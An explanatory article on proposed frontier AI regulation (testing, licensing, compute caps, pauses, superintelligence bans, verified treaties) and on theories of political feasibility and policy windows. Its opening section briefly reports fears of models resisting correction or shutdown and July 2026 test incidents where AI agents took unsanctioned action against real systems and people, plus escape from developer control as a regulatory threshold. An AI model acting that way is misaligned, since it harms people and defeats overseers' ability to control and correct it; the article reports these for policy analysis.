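# Planning for AI governance measures that are not yet politically feasible

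## The measures in question and who wants them

AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, the laws now in force for the most powerful AI systems mainly require companies to disclose information, such as how they manage risk or what has gone wrong. Some legislators, researchers and campaigners want rules that go further and would let a government stop a dangerous system before its release, slow the whole field down, or ban the most powerful kind of AI. Many of these measures have looked politically infeasible, meaning they had little chance of being adopted or staying in force however hard their supporters tried. Some supporters plan for them anyway because they expect circumstances to change.

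### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and it is general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task competently. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so lawmakers look for a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use outside estimates to place both below California's threshold.

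Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, but several leading companies say they aim to build one.

People who want binding limits on frontier models worry that these models could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or resist correction or shutdown. In July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Schwab and colleagues add a reason to regulate the developer: dangerous capabilities arise when a company trains a model, and every product built on that model inherits them. A regulator who looks at one product at a time can miss them.

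The fear about superintelligence is that people would lose control of it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists dangers ranging from economic displacement and lost liberties to human extinction. The institute later counted 71,390 signatures. Five Nobel laureates signed, along with religious leaders and political figures of the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the organisers' own polling, 64 percent of the public agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence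 For Now*, though a poll from the organisers of a petition is weak evidence of how much people care.

People can also want binding rules without having any view on superintelligence. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, bases her case on the principle that no industry should police itself, in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

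### Six measures, from the least to the most demanding

| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it would require or forbid | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pre-release testing | Frontier developers | Outsiders examine each model before release | A national legislature |
| Licensing | Frontier developers | No release without a regulator's approval | A national legislature, which must also create or empower the regulator |
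| Limits on computing power | Frontier developers, and perhaps the data centres they use | No training beyond a set amount of computation | A national legislature, or an agency with powers from it |
| Pause | Every frontier developer in the territory | No development of more capable AI until stated conditions hold | A national legislature; several governments together for a worldwide pause |
| Ban on superintelligence | Anyone able to attempt it | No development of superintelligence, for good or until stated conditions hold | As for a pause |
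| Verified international treaty | States, and companies through each state's own law | Whatever limits the parties agree, plus checks on compliance | National governments, and in many countries their parliaments |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a version of mandatory testing in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that did not comply could not deploy an advanced system, and the fine for deploying one anyway would be at least $1 million a day, according to the text on congress.wiki. Such testing can also lead to stricter measures. The bill would require the department to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the risk from superintelligence,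 welcomed the bill and notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the plan could include licensing or a new agency.

Under a licensing regime, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it, whereas under a regime of testing with a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the government objects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two American proposals from late 2026 that show the difference. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release and leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Jacobs and two colleagues in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the stronger of the two, even though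 only MONITOR is a full licensing regime, because SAFE would also impose government-set safety standards, cover models that a company uses only internally, and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. The ranking in the table is therefore rough, since a strict testing law can require more of a company than a lenient licence.

Limits on computing power apply before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what the finished model can do until they test it. This makes computation convenient to regulate, though it is an imperfect target because better methods get more capability out of the same amount. California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations determines which companies have duties but does not cap computation. The SAFE draft comes closer to a cap because it would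 allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, to limit how fast capabilities grow or to limit the "inputs" to frontier development. Computing power is one of the main inputs. Hashim and colleagues read the draft's powers over pace and human oversight as enough, in effect, to ban fully automated AI research.

A pause halts the development of more capable AI until stated conditions are met, though companies could go on selling the models they already have. How long it lasts depends on those conditions. It might last months if it ends when an agency publishes safety rules, or decades if it ends when scientists agree on how to control superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence is narrower in one respect, because developers could still improve their models up to some line, but the ban has to define that line for a technology nobody has built. A bill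 from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill's definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A developer would struggle to know in advance whether a training run would cross either threshold, so such a ban would probably need testing or computing limits to support it.

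A national law does not bind other countries, so some supporters of a pause or a ban want a treaty with verification, meaning methods for the parties to check each other's compliance. In the United States, ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. International work on AI has so far produced mostly soft law, meaning declarations and principles without legal force. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that states remain the decisive actors in this work, although many companies and civil society groups also take part. Natorski cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals for international institutions, some for bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

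### What is already law

By December 2026, the American states of California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares them. The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes separate obligations on general-purpose models that it classes as carrying systemic risk. In 2024 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not how capable AI may become.

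None of these requires a frontier developer to wait for a licence, caps computation or forbids superintelligence. Regulation elsewhere is thinner still. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Governments had set up bodies to study models but had given almost none of these bodies the power to act on their findings.

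### Who takes part

The companies most affected are the frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asking for more government oversight than President Trump wanted, and some employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. In October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft law. Under the draft, the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times, in *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Campaign groups distrust such offers partly because a company that drafts a rule can also propose its threshold.

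Those groups include organisations founded to work on AI and older ones with wider concerns. In September 2026 a coalition wrote to Senate leaders with a list of minimum demands: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the AI groups, signed alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Research institutes such as MIRI and the Institute for Law & AI supply much of the detail by analysing bills, drafting alternatives and working out what a regulator would need to know, and some also campaign.

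In the United States, legislators from both parties are interested in AI governance. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, leads the SAFE AI Act with Jacobs and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. But in mid-September, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

Four governments matter most. The United States and China have the frontier developers within their borders, so a limit that either country rejected would not cover a large part of the field. The EU has the most developed binding law but hosts no developer above California's threshold. The United Kingdom contributes mainly technical expertise, through its AI Security Institute. The American government has preferred voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review,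 and in September six companies signed an accord with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire the auditors by 31 December.

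### Why others oppose them

Opponents argue first that binding rules would hold back innovation too much. Tests and approvals take time and money, and they delay products that may be useful in medicine, science or ordinary work. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a new one can, so a licence may protect the firms it is supposed to restrain. Differing state laws add to the burden. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a Republican and a Democrat and published by Bloomberg Government, calls for a single federal framework that would both protect the public and support innovation. Their draft would also override, or preempt, many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal proposal on frontier safety up to then, but judged that such broad preemption would make it do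 more harm than good.

The White House's other main objection is rivalry with China, as Axios noted in *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue, the United States gives up a military and economic lead and the dangerous system gets built anyway. This is a strong objection to a pause or ban in one country, but a much weaker one to a test that takes a few weeks. A treaty binding both countries would answer it in principle if China agreed and each side could detect cheating, but opponents doubt both.

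Other people doubt the risk itself. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, records a long-running dispute over whether present methods, given more computing power and data, can lead to radically more capable AI. Someone who thinks they cannot will see a ban on superintelligence as restricting real research to prevent something imaginary. More moderate sceptics accept that AI can do serious harm but think ordinary law can deal with it, or that nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. The American government was dismissive for months. Bullock dates its change of tone to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill in cyberattack. That episode and the test incidents of July make it hard to maintain that frontier models pose no new danger. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, where the two sides disagree mostly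 about the burden of proof. Supporters of a ban would make developers show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, while opponents want evidence of the danger before a government forbids anything.

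## What it means to call a measure politically feasible

Many people who accept the case for licensing, a pause or a treaty still think none of them could pass, and call them politically infeasible. The phrase can mean that the votes are missing, the public is opposed, no serious politician would publicly support the measure, or the speaker simply dislikes it. Scholars mostly use it more narrowly, to mean that a measure lacks a reasonable chance of being adopted and lasting, even if its supporters try, given who holds power and what they want.

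People have long used "politically feasible" loosely. Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, argued that an analyst who calls a policy infeasible should be able to name the political constraint that blocks it. A constraint here is something that affects the result and that the policymaker does not control. Majone sorted political constraints into three groups: limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits, and the rules of the institutions that decide. Majone also complained that people confuse feasibility with political cost. A senator who would lose donors by voting for a licensing law faces a cost, but can still vote for it.

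Skodvin (2007), in *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy*, places the decisive constraint in the bodies that vote. Companies and campaigners have no vote in a parliament, so they can block a law only if their interests are represented by pivotal decision-makers, meaning those who can tip the result. Economic weight alone is not enough. When Norway introduced a carbon dioxide tax, energy-intensive industries on the mainland won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector had to pay although it contributed much more to the economy. To judge whether frontier developers could stop a licensing law, one would therefore have to know which senators they can influence and whether the bill needs those senators, not just how wealthy the developers are.

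### Possible at all, or likely enough

*Political Feasibility*, a 2012 article by the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, starts from the idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. It distinguishes a yes-or-no sense of feasibility from one that comes in degrees. An outcome is infeasible in the yes-or-no sense if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics. Soft constraints, such as an economic system, a voting rule or a political culture, only make success less likely, and they determine how feasible an outcome is.

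In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith defines both senses using conditional probability. Let P(O | A) be the probability of outcome O if an agent takes action A. The outcome is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if at least one agent has an available action for which P(O | A) is greater than zero. Its degree of feasibility is the highest P(O | A) among the available actions. The action must be available within the relevant period, because an outcome that nobody can produce this year may be achievable in twenty years.

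None of the measures now under discussion breaks a law of nature, so almost all of them are feasible in the yes-or-no sense. Lawford-Smith concludes that this sense is of little use in politics and that it is more useful to ask how feasible something is.

The condition "given that the agent tries" separates feasibility from prediction. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives the example of Australia invading Tuvalu, which Australia could do but virtually certainly will not. Similarly, a president who is sure to veto a licensing law could sign it. Lawford-Smith leaves out the agent's own unwillingness so that people cannot escape a duty by refusing to perform it, but counts everyone else's unwillingness as a soft constraint. How feasible an action is therefore depends on who attempts it. For example, lifting the restrictions on leaving North Korea is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un but hardly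 feasible for anyone else.

Southwood raises two difficulties for this approach. One is a hypothetical case in which the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water and save someone. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under the definition, which seems wrong. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, repairs the definition by requiring that the agent also be able to decide to act and stick to that decision.

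The other difficulty, which matters more for AI, is that a claim about what an agent can do needs an agent, and "humanity" or "the AI industry" may not be one. Lawford-Smith therefore counts as agents only individuals and groups that have some procedure for deciding together. On that view, it is misleading to say that the world could stop building more powerful AI, because nobody can decide for the world. Southwood replies that many of the most important political questions are about whether disunited people can unite enough to act, and that a definition that starts from existing agents handles those questions badly. A treaty between the United States and China is an intermediate case, because each government can decide for itself but not for the other.

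### Reaching a law and keeping it

The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked of any better society whether we can get there and whether we can stay, and Gilabert distinguishes these two questions. One American AI policy measure was easy to adopt but hard to keep. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, requiring developers to report on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. A statute is much harder to pass, but it is also harder to repeal for the same reasons.

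A law can also lose its force without being repealed. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European experts what would keep the EU AI Act effective as the technology changed. The experts rated money and staff for enforcement highest, with 84 percent calling them somewhat or very important, above drafting choices such as a technology-neutral definition of AI. The European Commission had meanwhile proposed loosening parts of the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

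If soft constraints can change, supporters of a measure can try to change them. Gilabert calls an obligation to do so a *dynamic duty*, meaning a duty to change present circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable, later. For example, workers campaigned for the right to vote, and their votes then made it feasible to win limits on working hours.

Such duties can change what one should choose today. For example, suppose two laws could pass this year, one clearly better than the other. If the better law would permanently rule out the ideal one, and the worse law would keep it within reach, someone who cares about the next decade as well as this year may choose the worse law. Gilabert warns that the choice should also account for the risks that the intermediate step becomes entrenched and never gives way to the ideal, or that it wrongs people along the way.

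### Technical feasibility, desirability and the Overton window

A measure is technically feasible if the tools to carry it out exist or could be built in time. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) treats technology as one of the resources that limit what can be done, and notes that this limit depends partly on what people know. For example, space flight was out of reach in 1900, although no law of physics forbade it.

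Readers of technical studies can easily mistake technical feasibility for political feasibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that verifying many international agreements on AI is likely feasible, even if governments need it very soon. But the study assumes "substantial political will", which it defines as committed support from key decision-makers, so its conclusion covers only what governments could check once they wanted to. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if states let them in, whereas most of the other methods need years of research first. This finding removes one objection to a treaty, but it doesn't show whether the Senate or Beijing would accept one.

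Desirability is also a separate matter, and the survey by Ojanen and colleagues shows how much experts' hopes can differ from their expectations. It was a Policy Delphi, which uses several rounds of questions to map disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards consensus. The researchers invited 203 specialists in the spring of 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks or campaign groups. They rated statements from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and desirability.

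One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance, such as treaties or international bodies, would exist by the end of the decade. Of the experts surveyed, 86 percent gave it one of the top two ratings for desirability, but only 28 percent did so for probability. The averages work out to about 4.4 for desirability and 2.9 for probability. Another statement, closer to a pause, was that governments would severely restrict ever larger models within a few years because of safety concerns. It scored lower on both measures, with 82 percent rating it neutral or unlikely and only 48 percent considering it desirable. The low expectations for strict limits on models therefore come partly from experts who did not want them.

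These numbers are limited in two ways. The panel was small, included almost nobody from industry, and answered two years before the alarms of 2026. More fundamentally, the experts were asked how likely global governance was, not how likely it would be if the major governments tried. Some of them may have thought that governments could agree but would not bother. Strictly, then, the result is a gap between what the experts wanted and what they predicted, although Ojanen and colleagues treat it as a gap between the desirable and the feasible.

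The *Overton window* is the range of policies that politicians can publicly support at a given time without serious political harm. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Being inside the window helps a measure but does not guarantee that it passes. Senators from both parties have proposed mandatory testing of frontier models without visible damage to their careers, but Congress has not enacted it. A measure outside the window can still become law, for example as an obscure clause in a long spending bill, even if few members would defend it in a speech. The window also varies from seat to seat. Bernie Sanders of Vermont can propose a ban on superintelligence, while a senator from another state might find the political risk too great.

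### Counting votes for a licensing law

Majone's advice to name the constraint is easy to follow in the United States, because the Constitution and the Senate's rules set many of the constraints as numbers. The table uses the party balance after the 2024 elections, with 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and allied independents in the Senate, and 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats in the House. It assumes that every member votes and every Democrat is in favour, which is generous to the measure.

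| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 3 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 75 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 20 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 20 |

The November 2026 election determines how many seats each party holds from January, but it doesn't change the number of votes needed to pass a bill. Neither party has held the 60 Senate seats needed to end a filibuster since early 2010, so a licensing law almost certainly needs votes from both. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and would probably exclude a duty to obtain a licence.

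Some of these barriers are harder to change than others. A majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule, which is the Senate's own, as majorities did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The two-thirds rules are harder to change because they are in the Constitution. A president can avoid the treaty threshold by making an executive agreement with another government, but the next president can usually withdraw from it.

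Invented figures show how the steps combine. Suppose that a coalition which tries hard has a 50 percent chance of getting a licensing bill through the House and, if that works, a 30 percent chance of finding 60 senators. The president then signs with a probability of 40 percent, and if there is a veto, Congress has a 5 percent chance of overriding it. The chance of enactment is

0.5 × 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.0645,

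or a little over 6 percent. If an enacted law has a 70 percent chance of surviving its first five years, the chance of both passing it and keeping it is about 4.5 percent.

Now suppose the president tries to get the same bill enacted. The president is certain to sign it, and members of the president's party follow, which raises its chances in the two chambers to 80 and 60 percent and its chance of enactment to 48 percent. A measure's feasibility therefore depends on who is trying to enact it, and the coalition might do better to lobby the president than the thirteenth Republican senator.

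### Agreements with China

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also needs approval from people at home. He called the set of agreements that a country's domestic politics would accept its *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

At the domestic level, a formal US treaty needs the support of 67 senators. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. China has no comparable independent legislature, but its leaders still have to weigh the interests of the armed forces, the security services and the companies that would be subject to the limits. Outsiders find these domestic constraints much harder to assess. A narrow win-set, meaning a small range of agreements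 that could win domestic approval, can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate will accept nothing weaker.

Suppose inspection regimes are ranked from 0 (no inspection) to 10 (foreign inspectors have access to everything). The US Senate will accept nothing below 6 because it fears cheating, and China will accept nothing above 4 because it fears spying, so no treaty is possible. If engineers then find a way to check chips remotely that makes the Senate equally confident at level 3, both sides will accept any regime between 3 and 4. The technical advance has made a treaty politically feasible without changing what either side wants. Scher and Thiergart have this kind of effect in mind when they suggest that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements.

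Verification works only if both governments would prefer a mutual halt to a race. In that case, the obstacle is distrust, which verification can remove. If one government would rather race even if it were sure the other would stop, better verification won't help. Supporters would have to change that government's view of its interests or offer it something in exchange for stopping.

### Why popular measures fail to pass

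Campaigners often cite opinion polls as evidence that strict rules are feasible. The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll surveyed 2,000 American adults. Its figure of 64 percent combined people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought it should never be developed. Those are different policies, and the first is easy to agree with because few people would say they want uncontrollable AI. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts support for a pause at almost 70 percent and for a treaty banning artificial general intelligence at more than 60 percent. It gives neither the wording of the questions nor the samples, so these figures show at most that the idea does not put people off.

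Even in a well-run poll, respondents can favour a pause without having to choose between it and lower prices, a growing pension fund, or a lead over China. Legislators respond to salience, the weight that an issue carries when people vote or act. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters favour a ban on superintelligence and 20 oppose it, but only two of the supporters and one of the opponents would change their vote over it. Despite the ban's 44-point lead in the poll, a legislator who backed it would gain a net one vote in a hundred at the election, and may well expect to lose more than that by angering a donor or a party leader.

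Skodvin draws on an analysis by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in which pollution taxes benefit almost everyone slightly and cost a few producers a great deal, so the producers organise and the beneficiaries do not. Frontier AI has the same division of interests between a handful of developers and the general public. Buchanan and Tullock's remedy was to compensate the losers so that they stop fighting the measure. In AI policy, the obvious compensation for developers is a single federal rule in place of many state laws, which is one reason preemption keeps coming up in negotiations.

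Voting thresholds magnify the effect of low salience. In April 2013, when polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, a Senate amendment to require them received 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

### Whether infeasibility is a reason to stop

The usual argument against working on a pause or a treaty is that the measure cannot pass now and still won't be able to pass during the years when it could do any good. Work on a measure that never passes is wasted, the argument goes, so supporters should spend their time on something else.

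Much depends on what "cannot" means in the opening claim. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, a later article, Southwood proposes that judgements of feasibility serve to settle which actions are worth deliberating about. If so, calling a pause infeasible excludes it from deliberation before anyone has weighed its merits, and a mistake at that point has serious consequences. Southwood's earlier article lists the mistakes people tend to make. They treat the unlikely as infeasible, call something infeasible because they think it wrong, or substitute one proposal for another, as when someone declares a carbon-neutral economy infeasible but has in mind one without higher petrol prices. Many dismissals of a pause make this last mistake. The speaker has shown that an American pause is infeasible if it must not affect share prices or the race with China, but has not considered a pause that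 accepts those effects.

A count of today's votes is weak evidence that the measure will stay out of reach. The constraints are mostly soft, meaning they can change, but they may not change soon enough for some supporters. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years gains little from a treaty that could pass in fifteen.

Work on a measure that fails may still be useful. PauseAI argues that campaigning for a pause also informs the public and makes moderate proposals look reasonable by comparison. Scher and Thiergart note that research on how to verify a treaty can also serve a domestic law. These benefits are plausible, but a campaign can also do harm by using up goodwill or hardening opposition. Whether to ask for more than one can win is a separate dispute.

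The argument is strongest when it is about priorities. PauseAI urges people who think a pause improbable to try anyway, unless they doubt the largest risks or have a better strategy in mind. Anyone with limited time has to decide whether that exception applies to them. Gilabert gives the case of a gunman who will kill your child unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You should obviously draw, even though the chance is 1 in 52, because nothing else can help. The answer can change when there are alternatives. In another of Gilabert's examples, striking workers can demand a 20 percent raise and probably get nothing, or ask for 10 percent and probably get it. If they are very poor, they should ask for 10. A 2 percent chance of a treaty worth 100 units of safety is worth less than a 40 percent chance of a testing law worth 10, but more than a 40 percent chance of one worth 4.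 Low feasibility lowers the value of trying without reducing it to zero, and the comparison depends on estimates of danger that the two sides already disagree about.

PauseAI also objects that pessimism about strong regulation is self-fulfilling. Pessimism can have this effect. A senator who privately favours licensing may keep quiet if nobody else seems likely to vote for it, and each senator's silence confirms the others' impression that it has little support. Donors and lawyers reason the same way, so no one drafts the bill. Threshold models of opinion change describe how, once a few people in such a group speak up, many others can follow.

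Structural barriers stay in place however confident people feel. Ending debate in the US Senate still takes 60 votes, a hostile president can still veto a bill, and the Chinese government does not base its view of its interests on what American campaigners think. Confidence can win over only people who want the measure but expect it to fail. Suppose that 45 senators would vote for a licensing bill in any case, ten would join if they thought it could pass, and 45 are opposed. If the pessimism vanished, the bill would have 55 votes, five short of the number needed to end debate. If 16 senators were waiting instead of ten, and 39 were opposed, it would have 61 votes, one more than it needed.

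## Policy windows and how they open and close

A measure that lacks the votes this year may have them in another, and the change can come within weeks. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when a proposal that normally could not advance has a real chance of adoption. Many plans for AI licensing, a pause or a treaty depend on such a window opening. The idea comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how issues rose to the top of the federal government's agenda in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

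### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon thought policymaking rarely followed the textbook order, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options, and a politician picks the best one. He built on the "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that they argued problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Someone may have a solution for years before finding a problem it fits. Kingdon described three "streams" that run separately and must meet before policy changes much.

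The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials think need action. Officials can give only a few of them serious attention, and severity alone does not determine which. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) says that people react more to a change in a number than to its level. People used to 10 percent unemployment hardly notice it, but a jump from 6 to 10 percent is news. A focusing event, a sudden and usually harmful event that draws attention to a problem, has most effect when it confirms an existing worry. How a problem is described also matters. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) presents the framework as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. For example, one senator may see an AI model that is good at hacking as a threat to national security while another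 sees it as an American asset, so they will want different laws.

The *policy stream* consists of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate ideas, criticise them and recombine them in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup". They gradually make proposals acceptable to one another, a process known as softening up, through informal conversations, papers, hearings and bills that may have no immediate prospect of passing. Kingdon found that proposals do better if they would work in practice, fit the specialists' values, have tolerable costs, and look acceptable to the public and to elected politicians. Many become narrower along the way. Mandatory testing of frontier models is fairly well prepared by these standards, since the Hawley and Blumenthal bill already specifies a department, a deadline and a fine. A ban on superintelligence has far more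 signatures but no agreed definition of what it would forbid.

The *politics stream* covers elections, changes of personnel, the balance among interest groups, and the "national mood". Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians and those around them perceive it, which can differ from the polls. Senators who think voters do not care about AI may therefore discount a favourable poll.

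A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that brings the streams together by investing time and reputation in attaching a favoured proposal to a problem and a political moment. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney and Zahariadis expect them to do better if they are persistent and have access to people in power, because most attempts fail and opportunities are brief.

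Preparing a proposal early raises the chance that the conditions for adopting it will coincide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that high attention to AI, receptive politicians and an acceptable proposal are each present in one month out of five, independently of one another. All three coincide with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or about one month in ten years. If a proposal is always ready, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or about one month in two years. In practice, the three are not fully independent. Officials may pay lasting attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists, which would make preparation even more valuable.

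### What opens a window and what closes it

Some windows are predictable, such as annual budgets, elections and the arrival of a new president. During the American presidential transition of 2024–25, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, coached outsiders on how to use one. Its *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity* advises them to have a detailed proposal ready before anyone asks, because a transition team will not wait while they write it. Other windows open after a disaster, a scandal or, as with ChatGPT, the release of a product.

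Early in 2026, the policy researcher Anton Leicht forecast in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) that a window for federal AI legislation would open in January 2027 and close around late 2027. He expected little legislation before the November 2026 midterm elections, because Democrats could campaign on the issue and hoped for better terms in the next Congress. Once that Congress met, he expected far fewer members to be content with doing nothing. The window would close when presidential candidates started looking for issues that set them apart, since those who wanted to campaign on AI would have a reason not to settle it first.

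Most windows close before anyone uses them. Kingdon gave several reasons. Attention moves on, receptive officials leave, or nobody has a workable proposal. Advocates may also try, fail, and become unwilling to put in more effort. A window can also close after a law passes, even a weak one, because legislators tend to feel that they have dealt with the problem.

An open window also attracts competing proposals, because people rush to attach their own measures to a major bill that looks likely to pass. Leicht therefore doubted that the 2027 window would produce a good law. Members would be acting mainly because they felt they had to do something, and careful provisions on frontier AI could drop out during the bargaining.

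### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon asked why a proposal advances at a particular moment. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied a pattern that appears over decades, in which most policies barely change from year to year but a few change enormously. Their theory, *punctuated equilibrium*, takes its name from evolutionary biology.

Punctuated equilibrium theory starts from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at once. They leave the rest to small communities of specialists, officials and interested companies. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by a single interest a *policy monopoly*. An institution controls the decisions, and a favourable public image justifies leaving that institution alone. American civilian nuclear power was a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Such systems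 resist pressure through *negative feedback*, which *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) compares to a thermostat turning up the heat when the temperature falls.

The monopoly breaks when the image changes. Opponents of nuclear power drew attention to danger and environmental damage, and people who had stayed out of the issue began to demand a say. *Positive feedback* can then take over. Politicians talk about the issue, the public worries more, and that gives other politicians a reason to talk about it too.

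Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe federal crime policy in the late 1960s as an example of one of Kingdon's windows. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then went back to moving separately. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the initial cause.

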